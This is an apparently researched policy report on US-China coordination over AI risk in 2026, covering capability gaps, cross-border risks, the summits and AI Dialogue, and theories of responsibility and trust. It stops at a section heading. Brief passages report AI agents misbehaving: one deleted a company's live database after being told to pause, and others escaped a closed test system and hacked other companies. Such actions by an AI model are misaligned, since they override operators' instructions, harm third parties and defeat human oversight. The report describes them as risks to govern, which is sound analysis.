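# Shared responsibility and mutual trust in US-China coordination on artificial intelligence

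## Responsibility, trust and the risks the two countries share

The United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the world, and each government treats the other as its main rival in the technology. Coordination between them could take the form of a promise, a common rule, a joint test or a line for urgent warnings. The case for it is that companies in both countries create the danger, a model built in one can cause harm in the other, and neither government can shut down the other's laboratories. The case against it is that each side fears its own restraint would give the other an advantage. Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, call cooperation between the two countries crucial and look for subjects on which it might begin. Others would rely on checks instead of goodwill,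 and some doubt that either will work.

### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

The strongest publicly released models are American. The best open-weight models, those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Specialists call the most capable models at any given time frontier models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no threshold for size or compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model within a few months, as more capable ones are released.

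Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open-weight model's lag by counting how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index of ability. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. The figures cover only publicly available models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

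Estimates of the gap vary with the measure used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that, on a different index, the Chinese model scored 55 at its launch in October, ahead of three leading American models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. In the spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. The gap also seems wider in hacking than in general ability. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months overall in May, and of six to seven months for hacking in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for hacking in midyear, down from six to ten in its previous tests.

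Three to eight months is a fair summary, and even eight months is short for diplomacy. Scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing note in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) that the two heads of state agreed in May 2026 to launch government talks on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments announced the resulting AI Dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, only in late September. That took longer than Raschka's 93 days. In that time, an ability that an American company had kept behind its own safeguards could have appeared in a Chinese model that anyone can copy, with no way to recall the copies.

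### Four risks that cross borders

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it and they cannot stop it, or cannot stop it in time. Concern has grown with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help. The World Internet Conference cites a case from July 2025 in which an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. The damage stayed inside one firm, and the platform added safeguards afterwards. The case shows that an agent with real permissions can override a plain instruction, but not that one could escape its operators for good, and the conference's experts concede that the conditions for such a catastrophe remain poorly understood. The risk is international because an agent that can break into a neighbouring computer over a network can also break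 into one abroad.

Criminals or terrorists can misuse an AI model even when it works properly. According to the same experts, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation has since April 2025 recorded campaigns in which attackers used AI-generated voices to pose as senior American officials, aiming to gain access to accounts, sensitive information or money. Chinese scholars also worry about graver uses. Tsinghua CISS lists biological risks and help for terrorist organisations among the problems both countries face.

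*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examines how much a freely available model could help an attacker. In July 2026, British and American government testers had Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no live defenders and contained a deliberate way in. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had to disable the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do, so a criminal may well get more help from Kimi K3 even though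 it is less capable.

Defenders can also download open-weight models. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts such models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can later stop millions. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their methods in a week.

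The best-known cross-border attack on infrastructure came in May 2017, when WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked computers and demanded payment, reached some 150 countries within days. It forced English hospitals to cancel appointments, knocked out payment systems at Chinese petrol stations and disrupted the American delivery company FedEx. WannaCry did not involve AI. It exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, and it succeeded because so many owners had not installed the fix. AI can shorten the time between a fix and an attack that exploits the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. This result may not carry over to systems such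 as power grids, and writing an attack is only one stage of using it. Still, prompt updating, the standard defence against attacks like WannaCry, does not protect owners whom attackers reach before the update does.

Military escalation by mistake is the risk that one side misreads an accident or a faulty signal as a deliberate act and responds with force. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said its planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had used outdated maps and databases. Chinese officials did not accept the explanation, and Beijing suspended military contacts. Software that proposes targets or interprets warning data could repeat the planners' error across many targets and leave officers less time to notice it. This danger has led to demands for human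 control, which means that a person, not a machine, makes a given decision, above all the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The two governments' interests align more on some of these dangers than on others. Neither gains from a model that escapes its operators' control or helps terrorists with laboratory work. But each may want the means to attack the other's infrastructure networks in a war, and each may want military AI even though it fears an accident. A World Internet Conference study with Chinese and British co-leads covered civilian risks but left out military uses, though it calls them an important part of AI safety governance.

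### What responsibility means

Under responsibility-based governance, states say what their power over a technology obliges them to do for each other and the world, and then answer for whether they do it. The idea appeals to people who think a treaty with inspectors is years away. But "responsibility" has several meanings, so two governments can agree on the word while meaning different things.

Responsibility can be a duty that a state accepts before anything goes wrong, making it clear who must act. For example, a government might promise that its companies will test every frontier model for hacking ability before release, or that it will warn the other side when a dangerous model leaks.

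Responsibility can also mean blame after harm, which requires somebody to establish what happened, who caused it and what is owed. This is hard for AI. If a thief in a third country strips the safeguards from a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to rob an American hospital, the candidates for blame include the thief, the developer, the government that allowed the release and the hospital that ran old software. Attribution is slow even when AI isn't involved. Washington did not publicly accuse North Korea of the WannaCry attack until December 2017.

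In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mine explosions that had killed British sailors in the Corfu Channel. The court found that Albania must have known of the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. The case connects the two meanings of responsibility, since it shows that a state can be blamed for neglecting a duty to warn. The same reasoning would naturally apply to a government that knew of a runaway model and kept quiet.

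A third view is that the United States and China, as great powers, owe more than other states because they can do more harm and more to prevent it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly reflects this idea. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and commits its parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many states without nuclear weapons complain that the five have kept their privileged status while neglecting their duty to pursue disarmament, and a two-power arrangement on AI would invite a similar complaint.

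The World Internet Conference proposes dividing responsibility according to each actor's "actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications", its access to information and its ability to respond. This is sensible for a closed model, because the developer can monitor its use and cut off a customer. The rule works less well for an open-weight model. The developer's control ends at release, so most of the responsibility would pass to whoever downloads the model, and any duty that binds the developer has to apply before release.

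A government that warns its rival about an escaped model does its duty but also gives the rival evidence for an accusation. Unless the two agree beforehand on how they will treat such an admission, silence will often look safer. Reporting habits are weak in any case. In the conference's review of 24 countries, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

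### Trust, predictability and verification

Mutual trust is each side's belief that the other would rather keep to a bargain than exploit it, even if cheating would go unpunished. Trust in this sense doesn't require friendship or shared values. Formal models of trust express this belief as a probability.

Predictability requires less than trust. One government may expect another to keep a promise, without trusting its motives, because breaking the promise would damage the other's interests or bring retaliation. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, published *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) after the Beijing summit of May 2026. The analysis predicts that the two countries will manage tensions, test commitments and limit risks while their core conflicts remain unresolved. This kind of predictability can support a good deal of cooperation, but it lasts only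 as long as the incentives do, and a single new AI model might change them.

Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping a commitment. Suppose both governments promised to keep models above a certain level of hacking skill from public download. An American official who trusts Beijing believes it wants the promise to work. One who only finds Beijing predictable expects it to comply because Chinese hospitals and petrol stations would suffer from attacks too. An official who can verify the promise downloads the next Chinese model and tests it, much as American and British testers did with Kimi K3, without having to guess at Chinese motives. But this only works on models that are publicly available, and not on a stronger model that a company in either country trains and keeps to itself. For that model, the official would again have to guess at motives and incentives, or bargain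 for access.

### Small steps and the channels for talking

A confidence-building measure is a limited step, such as a notification or a hotline, that lowers the risk of misreading the other side without restricting weapons or technology. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, NATO and Warsaw Pact states agreed to give 21 days' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. This gave each alliance less reason to mistake the other's manoeuvres for the start of an invasion, without requiring either to cut its forces.

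The planned incident channel, a direct line for each government to warn the other of a serious incident involving its AI models, is a measure of this kind. The two countries agreed to it in September 2026, along with faster work on military crisis communications, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The governments will have to settle what counts as an incident. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event that causes consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure or lost property. Read strictly, this definition excludes a model that someone stopped just before it caused harm, which may be the case the other government would most want to hear about.

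Diplomats classify the talks behind such measures by who takes part. Track 1 talks, such as the AI Dialogue, are between governments. Track 1.5 talks bring together outside experts and officials, who usually attend in a private capacity. Track 2 talks involve only outside experts; Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have run one on AI since October 2019. Track 2 participants cannot commit their governments, so they can try out ideas without their governments having to defend them. Tsinghua CISS argues that the expert consensus built in such meetings can eventually support official talks. It has an interest in saying so because it hosts one of these dialogues. Government talks did follow years of expert meetings, but this does not establish that the meetings led to them.

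## What the two governments have agreed since 2023

American and Chinese officials have had two confirmed meetings on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Their presidents discussed AI at five meetings between November 2023 and November 2026. The two governments issued separate accounts of each of these meetings, so the record consists largely of paired texts that overlap but do not fully match.

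### Woodside and Geneva

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023, most of their agenda concerned repairing relations. Beijing had suspended several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. At Woodside the presidents restored high-level military contacts and revived cooperation against the fentanyl trade. They also agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. According to the American account, the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced systems and improve AI safety. The Chinese account only listed a government dialogue on AI among the results. Neither account gave a date for the talks or named an official to lead them.

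The talks took six months to arrange and lasted one day, May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council (the president's foreign policy staff) and Seth Center of the State Department led the US delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning agency and the internet regulator. Before the talks, American officials told reporters that they expected no agreements and would not bargain over US controls on technology exports.

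The two delegations exchanged views, each explaining its approach to AI safety and its concerns. The White House afterwards called the discussion candid and constructive, and said its delegation had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. China described the tone in similarly polite terms, but protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology. The delegations issued no joint text and set no date for a second round.

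That round never took place. In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Beijing, and the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned a second AI session "at an appropriate time". In November Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, credits the Geneva talks with producing that statement. The talks may have helped, but the statement came from the presidents six months later, and neither government's account of Geneva had mentioned nuclear weapons.

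In 2024 the two countries also backed each other's non-binding resolutions on AI in the UN General Assembly: an American one in March on safe and trustworthy systems, and a Chinese one in July on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Then Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and tariffs crowded out most other business. aisafetychina describes a two-year freeze in which the governments held no formal discussion of AI risks. The gap between the Geneva session and the next one that took place was 28 months.

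### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's trip to Beijing on May 13–15, 2026, was the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. Four days after it ended, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments. In the statement carried in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo did not say which risks the talks would cover or who would conduct them. He described the two countries as leading AI powers that need to promote the technology's development and improve its governance.

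The American account came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and was narrower. During the summit, he told CNBC that the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent later ranked the AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. He thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. Beijing never officially confirmed his timetable, according to aisafetychina.

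Each side attributed the other's interest in talks to its own strength in AI. Bessent said Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead. By July, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators were arguing that Washington had asked for talks because it feared that China was pulling ahead. Asia Times expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda of Xi's return visit. In both explanations, willingness to discuss safety is a sign of weakness. A government that believes this about its rival has some reason to hide its own interest in talks.

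Specialists were cautious about the Beijing results. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists from Stanford University's DigiChina project, introduces the new channels for consultation as an "uncertain promise". Just before the summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS had urged the governments to look for narrow shared problems instead of a sweeping framework. aisafetychina lists Xiao's examples: technical exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises based on AI scenarios, talks on terminology, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. The September agreement includes a way to communicate about incidents, and in November Bessent promised something like the technical exchanges.

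### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier responsible for economic dealings with the United States, met in New York on September 20, a few days before Xi's state visit, for the eighth round of their trade consultations. The agenda was mostly tariff cuts, two new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade deal, with AI added. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the AI session on September 21. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, who on September 24 described it as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations.

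Berkowitz reported that Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that the American proposal covered incidents serious enough to threaten national security. In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very tight and that the two governments had left specific problems for November.

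Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25, and the two governments published their results as the visit ended. CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) gives the Chinese list of eight points. AI is the seventh, between drug enforcement and a pair of giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), gives the American list. It also covers many subjects, including a Chinese commitment to buy at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, as Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

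### The American and Chinese texts compared

The AI passages are only a few sentences long in each language, and both governments presumably chose the words with care.

| Subject | American text, as Stan and Berkowitz report it | Chinese text, from CCTV News |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agreed to establish" it |
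| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November this year |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No such line |
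| What counts as an incident | No definition | No definition |

The texts match on the essentials: a dialogue, its broad purpose, a further meeting and an incident channel. The most visible difference is over the name. Trump prefers "super intelligence" and, according to the American account, Xi agreed to use it, but Beijing's text uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence throughout. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), written in English for foreign readers, also uses "AI", so translation does not explain the difference.

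The choice of the word "superintelligence" could affect whether an official counts an event as an "SI incident". Researchers normally use the word for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human beings at nearly everything, a meaning that would exclude almost everything that might happen soon. The Trump administration uses it for AI in general, so even a malfunctioning customer service program would count. The Chinese wording is just as broad, but nobody will take it to refer only to machines that do not yet exist.

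Taken literally, the American phrase "by November" allows a meeting in October and the Chinese phrase "in November" does not, though the difference may only be loose drafting. Both rule out December. Both texts also refer to a "next" exchange, which means that both governments count the hurried session in New York as the first, even though it took place before the AI Dialogue officially existed.

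Beijing's verb may be more accurate. On November 10, more than six weeks after the White House announced that the dialogue had been established, Bessent told a New York audience that the two countries were still setting it up (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*).

The Chinese list ends with a separate paragraph on the two countries' armed forces, which agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The published wording does not connect the memorandum to the AI incident channel, although one event, such as a cyberattack by an AI agent on a military network, could concern both.

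### Why finance officials run the talks

The trade consultations began in May 2025, when the two governments met in Geneva to lower tariffs that had risen above 100%. Their joint statement set up a standing mechanism and named Vice Premier He Lifeng to represent China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer to represent the United States. By September 2026 this was the most used channel between the two governments, and AI was added to its agenda. In the 2024 AI talks, the foreign ministry had led for China, while a White House national security official and an American diplomat had jointly led for the United States. Neither country's finance ministry had a leading role in those talks.

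On October 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking the department in charge but did not name it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

The arrangement has advantages. Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, outrank the officials who met in Geneva in 2024, and see each other several times a year whatever happens with AI. A government that wants tariff relief also has a reason to attend. Officials who have already made deals with each other know how the other side bargains and what it can deliver, and this modest predictability can stand in for trust.

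The link to trade is also the main weakness. Either side can hold back on AI safety to gain something on tariffs, or cancel a meeting about dangerous models because of a dispute over soybeans. He Lifeng had already raised concerns about new American trade curbs in a July video call with Bessent, according to Global Times. Trade is often the cause when relations are at their worst, and that is when an incident channel is supposed to work.

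Expertise is another difficulty, because the Treasury does not test AI models. The American government's testers work at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. Neither finance officials nor trade negotiators command the forces that would use military AI. The lead officials can bring people with the relevant expertise, as Yang Tao did in 2024, but neither government has published an attendance list for the AI session in New York, so it is hard to know whether they did so there.

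Washington has also limited how far the talks may go. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, supported the dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Chinese commentators want almost the opposite. One aim for November in Yuyuan Tantian's commentary was to include more countries' views in the discussion. Diao Daming of Renmin University, quoted in China Media Group's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), expects the two countries to lead global AI governance together as its "twin engines".

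### Bessent's speech of November 10

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech at the sixtieth anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private American group that promotes contact between the two countries. Most of the speech was about economics. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which draws on the Treasury's text, reports that he described the Board of Trade, which is to ease tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and a similar board for investment. He insisted that the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple".

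Bessent said the AI dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. The dialogue also had an agenda, which was new. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

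This goes further than the September texts, which do not mention testing. But an exchange of best practices leaves each government free to ignore what it hears, and Bessent said he expected the exchange without suggesting that Beijing had agreed to it. At best, it could lead American and Chinese testers to measure dangerous abilities in the same way, which any later agreement about such abilities would require.

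Bessent also argued that, as the technology advances, the two countries will have to show that they can "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". The phrase resembles the idea that great powers have greater responsibilities than other countries, though Bessent did not say what those responsibilities were. He then warned against illusions, because American and Chinese interests would not always coincide. Trump had been even more reserved in September, when he agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead.

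Secretary of State Marco Rubio sounded more cautious on the same day. He told reporters after a G7 meeting that there had been conversations with the Chinese "at a technical level" but nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). He said the two governments had heard each other's perspective and the matter was still a work in progress. This is consistent with Bessent's account, which described what he expected, but Rubio's is the better guide to what the talks had produced by then.

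### Shenzhen, November 19

Trump and Xi met on November 19, 2026, for the third time that year, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the official Chinese account, contains very little about AI. Xi called on the two countries to step up communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. Trump listed farm goods, energy and "super intelligence" as fields for closer cooperation. The account uses the American term only when paraphrasing Trump and keeps "artificial intelligence" for Xi, two months after the White House announced a common vocabulary.

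The Chinese account reports only one agreement, which is to draw up an action plan for what the governments call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Trump and Xi first adopted that phrase in May, when the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described the relationship as based on fairness and reciprocity. In Shenzhen, Xi stressed that the leaders' agreements now needed action and that their teams had to keep up. An action plan could set dates and tasks for the AI Dialogue, but the Chinese account does not link the plan to the Dialogue.

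American officials made larger claims. On November 20 Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set safety rules for AI together, according to *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent counted this among the trip's main achievements. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" without discussing what superintelligence means. The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in the Chinese account.

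The Chinese account contains none of these agreements. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's version, and leaders often say things in private that their governments leave out of the public summary. Still, a commitment that only one side has announced is weak, because Beijing can deny it without contradicting anything it has published, and Washington has no Chinese text to cite if Beijing breaks it. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military pledge would work.

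### The exchange due in November

No public record shows that the November session of the AI Dialogue took place. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed it as due. A week later, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri on what the governments should discuss next, also listed it as due. News coverage in English and Chinese up to December 5 appears to contain no announcement of a session, a delegation, a result or a postponement.

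The officials may have met quietly. Rubio's remark about technical conversations shows that contacts can go on without a press release, and either government might prefer to keep a discussion of model testing private. But silence about a successful meeting would be odd, because Chinese state media reported the September session the next day and both governments had announced the November one in advance.

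Washington may also consider the Shenzhen meeting to have been the exchange. Bessent had announced beforehand that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue. He Lifeng sat in on it and Bessent had travelled to China for it, so the two lead officials were in the same city on November 19 and could have spoken separately about AI, though neither side has described such a conversation. A few sentences between presidents would be a poor substitute for the work that the negotiators had put off in September. Yuyuan Tantian had listed that work as a shared classification of AI risks and rules on which incidents to report and how fast.

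The simplest explanation is that the session was delayed. The Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions on November 16, three days before the presidents met. This may have soured the mood, but no public evidence links the restrictions to the missing session. The next obvious occasion for it is the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time. According to AsiaOne, the tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce also appear to be on hold until that meeting, and the same two officials will have to divide their attention between these issues and AI.

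### Talks held, bodies created and duties accepted

Three years of diplomacy have produced mostly talks. The only confirmed official sessions on AI are a day in Geneva and part of a trade round in New York. The presidents' meetings at Woodside, Lima, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen mattered more, because each official session followed from one of them and the only agreed sentence about the use of a weapon came from Lima. These meetings have become more frequent, with three of the five falling within about six months of 2026.

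The governments have also created two bodies for AI. The first, the dialogue that Biden and Xi agreed on at Woodside, met once and lapsed when the American administration changed. The second, the AI Dialogue of 2026, goes by two names and has held a first session that both sides recognize. The governments have agreed in principle that it will have an incident channel, but EconoTimes points out that they have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Board of Trade, which the presidents set up in the same months, shows that these governments can get a new body running quickly when they want to. It began operating in the week of the Washington summit, according to CBS News.

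The two governments have accepted few duties. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the clearest, because both governments published it. The military commitment from Shenzhen would be broader, but the American account is the only source for it. The September texts require neither government to test a model, restrict a release or warn the other about an accident. Even the incident channel only allows warnings, without requiring them. According to EconoTimes, Bessent said each side "should be able to" send prompt warnings about its models. Yuyuan Tantian asked for more, including deadlines for reporting and some consequence for a government that stays silent. The only AI commitment with a date was the promise to meet again by, or in, November.

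## The case for cooperation, with trust and without it

So far the United States and China have promised each other little about AI beyond further talks and a hotline for warnings. People who want them to promise more disagree about what would make the two countries keep their word. Some expect trust to grow if both countries state their responsibilities to the world and then meet them. Others think trust is unnecessary, because the two countries already share interests and can act on them in small steps that each side can check. A government that took the first view would put its effort into summits and public commitments, while one that took the second would start with methods of testing and the phone numbers of duty officers.

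### Duties that come with power

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that other states grant great powers special rights and in return expect them to manage their rivalry in a way that preserves order. *Special Responsibilities* (2012), by Mlada Bukovansky and five co-authors, develops the idea through the cases of nuclear weapons, climate change and global finance. States are equal in law but very unequal in power, and some problems require more from the strong than from the weak. The book argues that giving strong states particular duties gets these problems dealt with and gives everyone else a standard to hold those states to. AI would be a natural fourth case, because most governments can do nothing about a dangerous frontier model, while the United States and China can each regulate the companies that build one.

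In theory, a state gradually earns its rival's trust by announcing a duty and then fulfilling it even when that is inconvenient.

The best-known American version of this argument is more than twenty years old. Zoellick (2005), then deputy secretary of state, urged China in his speech *Whither China* to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international system. He was addressing the same private committee that Bessent addressed in November 2026. He said that all nations pursue their interests, but that a stakeholder also recognises that the system sustains its prosperity and works to sustain the system in return. He later explained in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) that the speech had stressed norms and not just forms, because China had already joined the institutions and the question was how it would behave in them.

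Zoellick linked responsibility directly to trust. He warned that other countries would hedge against China as long as they were unsure how it would use its power, and said Beijing could ease their worries by explaining its military spending, intentions and doctrine. He also doubted that shared interests were enough, since relationships built only on "a coincidence of interests have shallow roots".

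According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Robert Zoellick's Responsible Stakeholder Speech*, policy circles in both countries quickly took up the term "responsible stakeholder", though Chinese interpreters struggled to translate "stakeholder". Zoellick listed what China should do about North Korea, Iran, Sudan, counterfeiting and its exchange rate, but said much less about what the United States owed China. This was a weakness, because duties that one power sets for another are easily mistaken for demands.

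Chinese officials have used the phrase "responsible major country" since the 1990s. They often illustrate it with the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, when China promised not to devalue its currency and kept the promise while its neighbours' currencies collapsed and its exporters lost business. China also had its own reasons for holding the rate steady, including the stability of Hong Kong. Still, the promise was about as good a basis for trust as a promise can be, because it was specific, keeping it was costly, and anyone could check the exchange rate on any trading day.

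Chinese statements on AI are less specific. On September 28, 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and spoke of a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). A Chinese law professor writing in Beijing Review (2026) asked the two countries to compete responsibly where they must compete. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, doubts that the two countries can become partners in AI, but thinks they share at least a responsibility not to become "joint contributors to systemic, or even existential, risk". The two governments can accept that responsibility without liking each other.

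The British think tank BASIC and the University of Birmingham have tried to turn the language of responsibility into a method for dialogue, which Sebastian Brixey-Williams and Nicholas Wheeler set out in a 2020 report on nuclear responsibilities. Participants from states with and without nuclear weapons explain what they believe their own state is responsible for, and to whom, and hear the others do the same before anyone makes accusations. This avoids the one-sidedness of Zoellick's list. So far the programme has produced dialogue but no limits on weapons, so its effect on what states do remains unproven.

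An incident in the summer of 2026 suggests how the Birmingham method might work for AI. OpenAI disclosed in July that some of its agents had broken out of a closed test system and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, an American delegation using the method would first say what it thinks the United States owes the owners of a foreign network that an American model has attacked. It would raise its complaints about Chinese open-weight models only after that. The Chinese delegation would learn something about American intentions that it could compare with American behaviour after the next escape.

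Wheeler goes further in his book *Trusting Enemies* (2018), arguing that trust between hostile states can begin with two people. Friendly gestures are ambiguous, and a suspicious leader will dismiss them as tricks. Leaders who meet face to face can come to see each other as human beings with real fears, and Wheeler thinks this lets them read later signals correctly. His main example is Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, whose meetings from 1985 onwards led to a 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. The treaty also let each side inspect the other's missile sites, so personal trust helped produce an agreement with checks rather than replacing them.

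Another of Wheeler's cases ended badly. In February 1999 the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, rode a bus to Lahore to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, and they signed a declaration on reducing nuclear risks. Within months, India discovered that Pakistani troops had occupied heights on the Indian side of the Line of Control in Kashmir, and the two countries fought over them. Even if Vajpayee was right to trust Sharif, Pakistan's generals could still act differently. Similarly, a bond between Trump and Xi would not constrain the companies that build the models or the armed forces that use them, and it would probably not outlast either man's time in office.

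### Common interest between enemies

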